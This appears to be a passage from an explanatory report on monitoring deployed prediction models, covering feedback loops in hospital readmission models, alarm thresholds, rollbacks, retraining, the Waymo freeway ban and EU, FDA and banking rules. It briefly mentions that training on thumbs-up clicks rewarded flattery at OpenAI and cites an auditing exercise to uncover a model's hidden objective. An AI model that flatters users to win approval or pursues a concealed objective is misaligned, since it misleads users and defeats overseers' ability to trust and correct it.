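Performativity can also make a model look better than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model predicts a default, which makes a default more likely. In hospitals, a team may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient whose death a model predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how some predictions fulfil themselves, while some successful treatments make the model's predictions look like errors.

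van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it better. They now die sooner, just as the model predicted. The model separates the two groups even more clearly than before, and anyone monitoring its AUC would see a success.

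A falling AUC can therefore mean that patients are doing better or worse, depending on what the hospital did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show this for a simple case with two kinds of patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. If the hospital used to call nobody and now calls high-risk patients, a lower AUC means that the calls are helping. If it used to call everybody and has stopped calling low-risk patients, a lower AUC means that those patients now return more often. They also show that if predicted risks match actual results both before and after a model guides treatment, the model has changed nothing. Stable calibration would then mean that the calls make no difference, although a monitoring team would normally take it as a good sign.

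### Correcting the figures

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the model prevented and adding them back. For precision, the formula is

*true precision = observed rate among flagged patients − (causal effect of the model ÷ share of patients flagged)*

The causal effect is the overall readmission rate with the model minus the rate without it. In the example, 80 of 1,000 patients return instead of 100, so the effect is −0.02. The model flags a tenth of patients, which gives

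*0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40*

The hospital never observes what the rate would have been without the model, so Ansari and colleagues use the treatment's effect to estimate the difference. They multiply the average effect of a call by the share of patients who get one, then subtract the same product for the period before the hospital used the model. If nurses called nobody before and now call 10% of patients, and a call lowers the risk of return by 20 percentage points on average, the result is again −0.02.

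The method was tested on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the model had raised the probability of intervention by 0.16, observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and precision by about 65%, relative to their true values. A 65% error would make a true precision of 40% look like 14%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which another new test also prompted treatment. The size of the errors depends on how well the simulated treatment works, so these results don't predict the bias in any particular hospital.

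The method assumes that the model affects patients only through its flags and the treatment they prompt. It covers yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient. It also needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from ordinary records. If nurses call the patients who sound worst on the ward, those patients may return more often than others despite the calls, which would make the calls look useless. Statisticians can adjust for recorded differences between patients but can't verify that the records include everything that matters. The simulation didn't test this weakness, because its simulated clinicians didn't use information that only they had.

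If the hospital misjudges a treatment's effect, its estimate of the model's precision can be wrong by the same amount. If it believes that a call lowers the risk by 30 points when the true figure is 20, it will calculate a precision of 50% instead of 40%. The error is smaller when the model changes who gets a treatment without increasing the total, as in an intensive care unit that is always full, but only if the hospital misjudges the treatment's effect by the same amount before and after it starts using the model.

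### Choosing what to monitor

Feng and colleagues studied a similar readmission model, which estimates each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment within five days. They compared three criteria for raising an alarm and two sources of data. In the first source, clinicians decide freely who gets an appointment. In the second, the hospital assigns appointments at random, with known probabilities that can be higher for patients who seem likely to benefit.

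| Criterion | What it detects | Needs with clinicians' own decisions | Needs with random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of "will return" and "won't return" are each right often enough overall | A decline large enough to move the averages | A preliminary phase to learn whom clinicians treat; some patients of every kind with and without an appointment; no unrecorded reasons for treatment | Some patients of every kind with and without an appointment, which the design can ensure |
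| The same, within groups chosen in advance | A decline confined to one of those groups | The same, though the hospital can give less weight to groups that nearly always get the same treatment | The same, plus enough early data to set a limit for each group |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme for any kind of patient | Overconfident predictions, even in a small group | No unrecorded reasons for treatment | No extra assumptions |

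The criteria based on correct predictions rely on weighting. If clinicians arrange appointments for 80% of a certain kind of patient, the hospital counts each of the remaining 20% five times when it estimates what happens without an appointment. This fails if every such patient gets an appointment, because the hospital then has no patients to base the estimate on. This becomes more likely as clinicians follow a model more closely.

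In the simulations, the relation between patients and readmissions changed suddenly after 500 patients. Feng and colleagues varied the size of the change, who was affected, and whether it concerned patients with or without an appointment. They ran a form of CUSUM for each criterion. A naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when the change affected everyone, partly because apparent precision had already dropped when the model went into use. In some other settings it was among the slowest.

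Among the monitors that accounted for treatment, the one for overconfident predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change, especially when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Neither of the other two criteria was always better than the other. Checking groups helped most when the decline occurred in one of the listed groups.

Random assignment sped up detection when the change concerned patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change concerned those without one, because clinicians deciding for themselves had put more patients in that group. For the overconfidence criterion, data from random assignment and ordinary records worked about equally well. Feng and colleagues conclude that monitoring overconfidence with ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model.

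That conclusion depends on the simulated clinicians, who chose treatments using only the model's predictions and so had no unrecorded reasons for their choices. The overconfidence criterion is also harder to interpret, because an alarm could mean that the model has got worse, was badly calibrated from the start, or is wrong about a very small group. Ansari and colleagues point out that such tests show whether performance has changed but not by how much.

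### Withholding the score from some patients

The hospital could avoid much of this statistical work with a *hold-out*, a random group of patients whose scores the computer calculates but doesn't show to staff. Staff treat these patients as they would have without the model, and the hospital later compares the hidden scores with which patients were readmitted. The hospital can also measure the total effect of using the model by comparing the readmission rate in the hold-out with the rate among everyone else.

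The hold-out harms some of the patients in it, because they miss calls that would have kept them out of hospital. If the hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and holds out 10%, about 10 of those 100 would have had a flag. Four of the 10 will return, and calls would have prevented two of those returns. Over a year, that adds up to 24 preventable returns. The hospital will also have 120 hidden flags by then, which give a standard error of 4.5 points on the model's precision, barely enough to detect a fall from 40% to 30%.

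Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare two real models. One estimates the risk that people in Scotland will need an emergency admission within a year. Withholding this score probably does little harm, because their GPs have other information and time to act. The other, the Epic Sepsis Model, updates its estimate every 15 minutes for patients who may need immediate life-saving treatment. Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out for this model a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

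Patients who volunteer when asked for consent are rarely typical. Randomising whole clinics or regions gives neighbours the same care but makes treatment depend on where people live. Medical trials are usually justified because doctors don't know which treatment is better, but a hospital that keeps using a model presumably believes that it helps.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice when a model needs regular retraining, because a model retrained on distorted records gives everyone worse scores, while a hold-out limits the harm to a few people. For a model that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, they used partly synthetic data to estimate that holding out about 10,271 of 400,000 pregnancies over five years (2.6%) would minimise the expected number of cases. A hold-out meant only for monitoring could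 need a different size.

A hospital can also randomise the calls themselves, as Michigan Medicine did in a trial with 1,518 discharged patients. It wanted to know whether a newer readmission model ranked patients better than the LACE index it already used. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) used the trial's data to test a method that needs fewer patients. The standard analysis uses only patients who got no call, and it needed more than 1,000 trial patients for an 80% chance of confirming the newer model's modest advantage. The paper's method also uses patients who did get calls, weighting them by estimates of what would have happened without the call, and it needed only 200 trial patients for the same chance. The result is trustworthy only if those estimates are good, and 200 patients provide little data for making them.

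*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below the cut-off for treatment. The design doesn't require withholding treatment from anyone who would otherwise get it, but its results apply mainly to patients near the cut-off. Standard versions also assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which may not hold if the model keeps learning from earlier patients. The paper adapts the design for such models and tests it in simulations of a cardiovascular risk score.

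### Is the model failing, or the calls, or the staff?

The hospital could stop trying to measure the model and simply count readmissions, since preventing them is the aim. But very different faults can produce the same total:

| Situation | Flagged patients who would return without a call | Calls made | Flagged patients who return | All patients who return | Precision corrected with the old effect of a call |
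|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 40 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 40% |
| The model flags the wrong patients | 20 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 30% |
| Calls prevent a quarter of returns instead of half | 40 | 100 | 30 | 90 | 50% |
| Nurses call only half of the flagged patients | 40 | 50 | 30 | 90 | 40% |

Each fault raises readmissions from 80 to 90, so the total shows that something is wrong but not what. The total could also rise because of a bad flu season, or stay at 80 because another improvement in care hides the fault. Apparent precision is misleading here because it rises from 20% to 30% when the calls become less effective or nurses make fewer of them, as if the model had improved.

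The causal correction can be wrong too. In the last column, the hospital still assumes that each call lowers the risk by 20 points. This assumption hides half of the model's decline, because calls prevent fewer returns when more of the patients called weren't going to return anyway. It also makes an unchanged model appear to have improved to 50% when the calls get worse.

A hold-out in which staff call nobody would show the true precision in every row, given enough patients. It would also show that the model was not at fault in the last two rows, but not whether calls were ineffective or were never made. The hospital needs a record of the calls to tell these apart.

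A count of calls may still not explain why nurses made fewer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate four steps in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*: whether the prediction entered the decision, what the clinician decided, whether the patient received the treatment, and what happened afterwards. Hospital records often contain only the last two. If a patient got no call, the nurse may have ignored the score, had good reason to disagree with it, or tried to call and got no answer. A call also doesn't prove that the score had any influence, because the nurse might have called anyway.

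In a toy calculation from Yang and colleagues, clinicians follow a recommendation with one probability and the hospital carries out their decision with another. If clinicians follow it 90% of the time and the hospital carries out their decision 80% of the time, treatment matches the recommendation in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. The match rate is also 74% if the two probabilities are swapped, but the hospital would need to solve a different problem.

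Yang and colleagues recommend recording whether clinicians used the model, what they intended, what the patient received and why the two differed. A log showing only that a score appeared on the screen is not enough. The hospital should also check which patients staff leave out. In another of their examples, staff follow 70% of recommendations overall, but 90% for one half of the patients and 50% for the other. If treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in one half and does nothing in the other, the overall event rate is four points lower when staff follow 90% of recommendations in the half that benefits than when they follow 50% there.

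### Loans, recommendations and other loops

A lender's model shapes its own future training data, because only approved applicants leave a repayment record. People can also adapt to a model. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care might exaggerate their symptoms at discharge. The same reported symptoms would then no longer indicate the same risk.

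Feedback loops are common in product recommendation, according to Fybish and Susnjak. A shop that recommends a kettle will sell more of that kettle partly because more visitors see it. If the shop retrains its model on those sales, it may mistake its own influence for its customers' taste, much as training on thumbs-up clicks rewarded flattery at OpenAI. Chislett and colleagues suggest that a hold-out may be trivial to run for a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, since nobody's well-being depends on the prediction. The shop could also run one easily, by showing a random 1% of visitors a list that ignores the model and comparing their purchases with those of other visitors.

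That comparison can still miss influence that spreads between people. Fybish and Susnjak cite research in which online prediction systems, under certain conditions, polarise a population's preferences or push them towards consensus. If visitors in the hold-out pick up tastes from those who see recommendations, their purchases no longer show what people would have chosen without recommendations.

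## When should monitoring trigger an intervention, and which one?

Monitoring protects customers and patients only if someone acts on the results, and every intervention has drawbacks. Rolling back a chatbot undoes any improvements in its latest version, and withdrawing a readmission model leaves nurses without its scores. Statistical methods can estimate how often a threshold would cause false alarms, but the right threshold also depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed deterioration would do.

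### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the support assistant starts to deteriorate in 2% of weeks, and the company's monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks and in 5% of normal ones. Over 1,000 weeks, the monitor would raise 16 correct alarms in the 20 weeks when deterioration begins and 49 false alarms in the 980 normal weeks. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about 25%, would be correct.

If another week of deterioration costs the company 60 units, ignoring an alarm has an expected cost of 25% × 60 = 15. A rollback that costs 10 is therefore worthwhile, even though three out of four such rollbacks would be unnecessary. Retraining the model for 100 is not. The general rule is to act when

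*probability that the alarm is right × loss the action would prevent > cost of the action*

The calculation assumes that a rollback would fix any deterioration. If only half of deteriorations come from recent updates, a rollback prevents an expected loss of 7.5, less than the cost of the rollback itself.

The same alarm is also more likely to be correct at some times than at others. If deterioration begins in 20% of the weeks that follow an update, 80% of the alarms in those weeks are correct, and the expected loss rises from 15 to 48.

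The best first step is often to investigate. Suppose an engineer can establish within a day whether an alarm is real, at a cost of 2. The day's delay adds an expected loss of about 2.1 (a seventh of 15). Rolling back only if the alarm is real adds an average cost of about 2.5. The total is 6.6, compared with 10 for an immediate rollback. If the investigation takes four days, the total rises to about 13, so the company should roll back before investigating.

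Retraining may become worthwhile later, once the company has confirmed a deterioration that a rollback can't fix. By then the company is losing 60 units every week, and a successful retraining pays for itself in less than two weeks.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the company could make its monitor less sensitive, so that it misses more deteriorations but raises far fewer false alarms. Every alarm leads to a rollback that costs 10, and every missed deterioration lasts one more week.

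| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations caught | 80% | 60% |
| False alarms in normal weeks | 5% | 1% |
| Alarms that are right | 25% | 55% |
| Average cost per week if a missed deterioration costs 60 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Average cost per week if a missed deterioration costs 600 | 3.05 | 5.02 |

If ignoring a correct alarm causes a loss of 60, the strict setting has a lower expected loss overall, even though the average alarm at the sensitive setting justifies a rollback. The sensitive setting adds 43 alarms per 1,000 weeks, and only four of them are correct. Ignoring one of these extra alarms causes an expected loss of 5.6, which is less than the loss of 10 from a rollback.

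If the assistant gave advice about medicines, a missed deterioration might cost 600, and the sensitive setting would be much cheaper, even with the same monitor and data. The company doesn't need precise costs to choose between the settings. They cost the same when a missed deterioration costs 108, so the company only has to judge whether the true figure is higher or lower.

A threshold for intervening doesn't help if the measure it uses barely responds to the problem. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* covers models that predict death in hospital after surgery, which happens to about 1% of patients. In the first wave of the pandemic, the balance between the models' precision and sensitivity got drastically worse, but the AUC hardly changed, at least for one type of model.

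### Seven possible responses

| Response | Evidence needed | How easy it is to reverse | Who should be able to order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Any alarm or credible report | Nothing to reverse | Anyone who monitors the system |
| Add human review | An unexplained alarm, if reviewers could recognise the fault | Easy | The manager of the staff who use the outputs |
| Restrict use | Signs that the fault affects one task, group or place | Easy, once tests show that the fault is gone | The same manager, or a regulator |
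| Switch to a fallback, such as human staff | A serious fault that could affect any case | Easy, but the fallback must have enough capacity | The engineer or clinician on duty |
| Roll back | A decline that began after a recent change | Usually easy | The engineer on duty |
| Retrain | A confirmed change in the relation between inputs and results, and reliable new labels | Easy only if the old version is still available | The model's owner, after someone else has tested the new version |
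| Retire | Repeated failed repairs, or proof that an alternative works better | Hard, because staff and data connections move on | Senior management, with the people who depend on the system |

The order is approximate, because a rollback can take less work than human review. If reviewing a conversation takes five minutes, reviewing all 10,000 conversations a month takes 833 hours, the work of five or six full-time employees. Reviewing only the 2,000 conversations about returns would take about one full-time employee.

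Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human overseers can miss wrong outputs and introduce errors of their own. They also point out that people need enough awareness of the situation to take over safely from an AI system. A company that has let most of its support staff go may no longer have enough people who can do this.

A rollback restores the old software but doesn't undo what the system has already done. If an agent has paid refunds to the wrong customers, someone still has to recover the money. The old version may also make different errors, for example because it predates a change in the returns policy.

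Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of oversight, which need different people. In *real-time* oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. In *systemic* oversight, developers look at many cases together and may retrain or redesign the system. In *compliance* oversight, an official enforces rules or contracts, for example by requiring a hospital to retrain a model after reports from patients. Gaube and colleagues consider it most dangerous to make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, because this creates an illusion of control. An engineer who receives an alarm at 3 a.m. but needs a committee's approval for a rollback has this problem. The engineer should be able to order any response that is easy to carry out and reverse, while a decision to retire the system can wait for the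 committee.

### Failure rates and single events

A *rate-based* trigger goes off when the share of failures passes a limit. It suits failures that are tolerable one at a time, such as a customer having to ask twice. An *event-based* trigger goes off after a single occurrence, such as a refund paid to the wrong person.

Guan and colleagues distinguish between "soft" and "hard" failures in medical AI. In a soft failure, performance declines gradually as the data change. In a hard failure, one abnormal input, such as an unreadable image or an extreme laboratory result, can produce a confident but wrong prediction. A rate-based trigger may eventually detect a gradual decline, but a single wrong prediction will hardly change the rate.

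Event-based triggers work only for events that should almost never happen. If the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 1,000, a rule to shut it down after each case would do so about ten times a month. Preventing the assistant from answering medical questions at all would be better.

A regulator restricted Waymo's driverless taxis even though their average safety record was excellent. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. But on 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, another car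 tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't appear in its crash figures. Even if they had been crashes, they would have made little difference to the average. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered roughly 50 million miles, which implies about 64 Waymo crashes. Three more would have raised Waymo's rate to 1.34 and reduced its advantage from 68% to 67%.

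The average also combines very different conditions. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of its 270 million miles were probably on other roads. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT quoted by Sataua, says that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the current technology may differ from the technology in use for many of those miles.

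The regulator also had evidence that an earlier repair had failed. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective actions, and Waymo had begun gradually resuming freeway rides in late July. Paoletto (2026) quotes the DMV's concern about "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. A few repeat incidents can show that a repair hasn't worked, even when they are far too few to change a crash rate.

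Restricting a service instead of stopping it limits the harm from a wrong decision. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV modified Waymo's permit to exclude freeways. Waymo's cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on other streets. The company also paused driverless freeway rides in other states, which the order didn't require. The ban could still do harm if Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, because passengers who switch to ordinary cars would face a higher risk. To judge whether the ban reduces risk overall, the DMV would need crash rates for freeways alone and an estimate of how often a car that enters a closure will hit someone.

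### Rules for stopping and restarting

After an alarm, people can easily find reasons to wait, such as a small sample, an unusual week, or a fix due on Monday. Some of these reasons are good, but the people who built the system have an interest in believing them. Keyes and colleagues note that complex organisations often have conflicting priorities and definitions of success. If the assistant's success rate falls to 74%, a manager responsible for costs and one responsible for complaints may well disagree about what to do. They should agree on the response in advance, as the company did with its tolerance.

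The monitoring plan already names the measure, the response and the person who must act. It should also state the limit, the number of cases and the deadline. The person responsible can be allowed to make an exception, but should have to record the reason and an end date.

Restarting should require stronger evidence than stopping. Suppose the company switches the assistant off when its success rate in 400 conversations is below 75%, and later tries it on another 400 while staff handle the rest. If the limit for restarting is also 75%, an assistant with a true rate of exactly 75% will pass about half of the trials, and the company may keep switching it on and off. With a restart limit of 80%, that assistant will pass only about 1% of the trials. But a fully repaired assistant, with a true rate of 80%, will fail about half of them and stay off for longer.

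To show that a repair has worked, tests have to recreate the situation in which the system failed. A period without errors isn't evidence if the system was switched off. Suppose a driverless car wrongly enters one construction closure in 200. To show with 95% confidence that a repair has brought the rate below that, the repaired car has to handle about 600 closures without an error. Miles on clear roads don't count. California requires Waymo to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather this evidence while someone is ready to intervene.

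### When staff ignore alarms

If only 25% of alarms are correct, there is a 24% chance that any five in a row will all be false. Staff who don't expect this may decide that the monitor is broken. If they then ignore half of its alarms at random, they will respond to only 40% of deteriorations instead of 80%, although the monitor works as well as before. The lending team mentioned earlier acted on none of the several alerts it received each week.

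The company should require staff to record a decision on every alarm, even if they decide to do nothing. If nobody responds within a day, a cheap and reversible measure can start automatically, such as human review of large refunds. When staff keep deciding to do nothing, they may be missing real problems, so someone should recheck a few of those cases. If the decisions were right, the company should raise the alarm threshold or remove the monitor.

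### When retraining helps

Retraining helps when the relation between inputs and results has changed and the new labels record that change correctly. For example, a new home-care service might keep many frail patients out of hospital, so a model trained on older records would overestimate their risk of admission. If every patient's risk has changed by a similar proportion, recalibrating the scores is usually enough. This needs fewer cases than retraining and leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

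Retraining on corrupted data can turn a temporary fault into a lasting one. Suppose a data feed starts recording the length of a hospital stay in hours instead of days, so a three-day stay appears as 72. A model retrained on those records learns that 72 means a short stay. When an engineer repairs the feed, the same stay appears as 3, and the model treats it as three hours. Before retraining, the hospital should check its data for faults and check whether its own interventions have changed the labels, as the nurse's calls do.

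Even correct new data can make a model worse at older tasks, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Guan and colleagues warn that an updated model may lose what it had learned about rare conditions or particular groups of patients, which would harm similar patients in the future. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old cases into the new training data, limiting how much the model can change, or leaving critical parts unchanged.

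The new data may also suit one place better than another. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks. When they retrained it on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals, its performance at academic hospitals consistently declined.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

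Retraining on a schedule is simple and doesn't depend on a monitor detecting a problem, but it can cause a lot of unnecessary work. Guan and colleagues cite a study of four models that predicted deaths in hospital, based on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models remained effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. If each retraining cost 100 units, monthly retraining would cost the support company 1,200 units a year. Retraining after every alarm from the sensitive monitor would cost about 340, although three-quarters of those alarms would be false.

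Subasri and colleagues compared the two approaches using records from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. They trained their model on data from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020. A drift detector compared the model's recent outputs with earlier ones, without needing to know which patients had died. When it found a significant shift, the researchers updated the model. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days, or than leaving the model locked during the COVID-19 pandemic.

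The paper reports that the updated model's AUC was 0.44 higher than the locked model's, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a P value of 0.007. An improvement that large is hard to believe, and the 0.44 may be a misprint. The original model's AUCs were 0.75 to 0.87 across several groups of diagnoses. If the updated model had scored 0.87, the locked one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The largest fall the paper describes for any single group after a data shift is 0.26. The detector also found only a temporary shift in April 2020, and none when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data.

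The direction of the result is more credible than its size. But the comparison may favour triggered updating, because the researchers tried many settings for the trigger and the updates, apparently on data from the same period they used to judge the results. They also simulated the updates on past records, so the study can't show whether patients would have been better off.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, another COVID-19 study, used records of 34,912 hospital patients from March 2020 to May 2022. The models' calibration drifted, while their ability to rank patients fluctuated only slightly. Updating mainly helped calibration, which was significantly better in models that monitored and updated themselves than in static versions. This is another reason to doubt an AUC gain of 0.44 and to try recalibration before full retraining.

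An alarm based on inputs or outputs can miss a change such as the new returns policy, so an organisation that retrains only after such alarms may wait too long. Its developers can instead train a candidate model every few months and test it against the current one on recent cases that neither has seen, on a fixed set of older cases, and on each important group. They release the candidate only if it is better by an agreed margin and no group gets worse by more than its tolerance. They also keep the old version ready to run, so that a bad retraining costs 10 units for a rollback rather than another 100 for a new model.

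## Who is obliged to monitor, and who can?

Responding to a deterioration usually takes information from more than one organisation. A supplier knows when it changed its model, while the organisation that uses the model (the *deployer*) can find out what happened to its customers or patients. The support company rents its language model, so the information is divided roughly like this:

| Information | Model supplier | Support company |
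|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model and its servers | Knows them | Knows what the supplier announces or what its own tests detect |
| Changes to help pages and returns policy | Rarely knows them | Knows them |
| Conversations | Processes them, but privacy terms may stop staff from reading them | Can usually read them |
| Whether a problem stayed solved for 14 days | Doesn't know unless the company reports it | Can find out |
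| The same fault at other customers | Can look for it | Can't see it |

Attendees at NIST's workshops called this "information asymmetry in monitoring". Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to training data samples, and the team without access failed. A drop in quality is easier to notice than a hidden objective, but finding the cause of the drop may require the same kind of access.

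### European Union: duties on both sides

The EU's AI Act gives the main monitoring duty to the *provider*, which develops a system (or has someone else develop it) and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that builds and uses its own readmission model can therefore be both provider and deployer. The duty covers only *high-risk* systems, which include many AI medical devices and systems for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. An ordinary customer-support assistant would usually not be covered.

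Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints isn't enough. The effort should be proportionate to the risks. The aim is to check that the system still meets the Act's own requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight. If the nurse's calls stopped helping patients while the scores stayed accurate, a provider could follow its monitoring plan and find nothing wrong.

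Deployers have a narrower duty under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it. These articles don't list the results a deployer must send back. If the instructions don't mention readmissions, the provider may never receive the labels it needs.

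Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. That is long enough to record whether a patient was readmitted within 30 days. But a loan default can take 12 months to appear, so a lender that kept logs for only the minimum period would delete them before it knew whether the borrower had defaulted.

### European Union: later dates and a voluntary template

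The Commission originally had until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, instead requires it to issue guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. According to a recital in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers argued that a voluntary template lets providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. A document on IPEX, an information-sharing platform for EU parliaments, lists the monitoring guidelines as in preparation.

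The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. If the Commission publishes its template on the last permitted day, providers of systems for the listed purposes will have three months to use it before the duties apply.

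Readers of the law disagree about whether Article 72 was postponed too. The postponement lists three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore treats monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some product-linked systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reporting, which is in the same chapter as Article 72. The later dates seem more workable, because the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that providers must check under Article 72.

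The Act's high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption includes copies sold after that date. For example, a private hospital could buy a readmission model in 2031 that first went on sale in 2027, and the Act's monitoring duty wouldn't apply if the design had stayed the same, though medical device law has its own monitoring rules. Even a locked model can get worse as the hospital changes, and the exemption gives its provider a reason to put off a redesign.

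### United States: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its *Request For Public Comment* (30 September 2025) says that many AI devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinic. The agency asked what organisations measure after deployment, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they define and respond to deterioration. It was particularly interested in methods already used at scale with patients or health care workers.

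The request for comments closed on 1 December 2025. It was not draft guidance and proposed no change in policy. Burgon and colleagues at the FDA have since published their method for judging updates in a research paper, which doesn't oblige manufacturers to use it.

A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA, describing the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Knobbe Martens' *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* mentions the agency's guidance on such plans for AI devices. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

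If the readmission model counted as a device, its plan might allow a yearly recalibration as long as predicted and actual readmission rates agreed to within one percentage point afterward. Adding doctors' notes as an input would fall outside that plan. The plan would make repairs faster, but someone would still have to notice that the model needed one. The test in the plan also needs to account for the nurse's calls, because they have altered the records used to check the model, and a recalibrated model could therefore pass for the wrong reason.

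### Banking: monitoring and outcomes analysis

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* separates two activities that are easy to confuse:

- *Ongoing monitoring* evaluates whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions may have changed.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

A lender can start ongoing monitoring immediately, but it can't do outcomes analysis until the year's defaults are known. The two can overlap, since regular monitoring reports may include outcomes analysis.

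The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April, replaced the version supervisors had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it with two other banking agencies and expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

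The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, thinks the 2011 version implicitly covered them, so the written guidance has narrowed just as banks have more of these systems to supervise. It covers a bank's loan model but not its support chatbot, although the agencies still expect the bank to choose suitable controls for the chatbot. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

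The advice on bought models would be useful outside banking. A bank should monitor a bought model and analyse its outcomes even if the supplier withholds its code, data or methods. Outcomes analysis needs only the model's outputs and the later results. The bank can therefore discover that a model has become inaccurate, but it may need the supplier's help to find out why.

### What a supplier can promise

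A customer could try to get that help through a contract. Service agreements for online software usually guarantee availability and sometimes a maximum response time, but neither guarantee covers wrong answers.

A model supplier has good reasons not to guarantee that 80% of problems will stay solved. It doesn't control the company's help pages, returns policy or case mix, and a change in any of them could lower the figure to 70%. It also can't verify the 14-day labels, which the company would have a financial interest in interpreting strictly. And a promise never to change the model would prevent security fixes as well as harmful updates.

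These reasons are weaker when the supplier caused the decline. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, for example, the product stayed online, so a promise of availability would not have helped the users who objected. A dated model name also offers limited protection, because customers usually can't verify which model they are getting.

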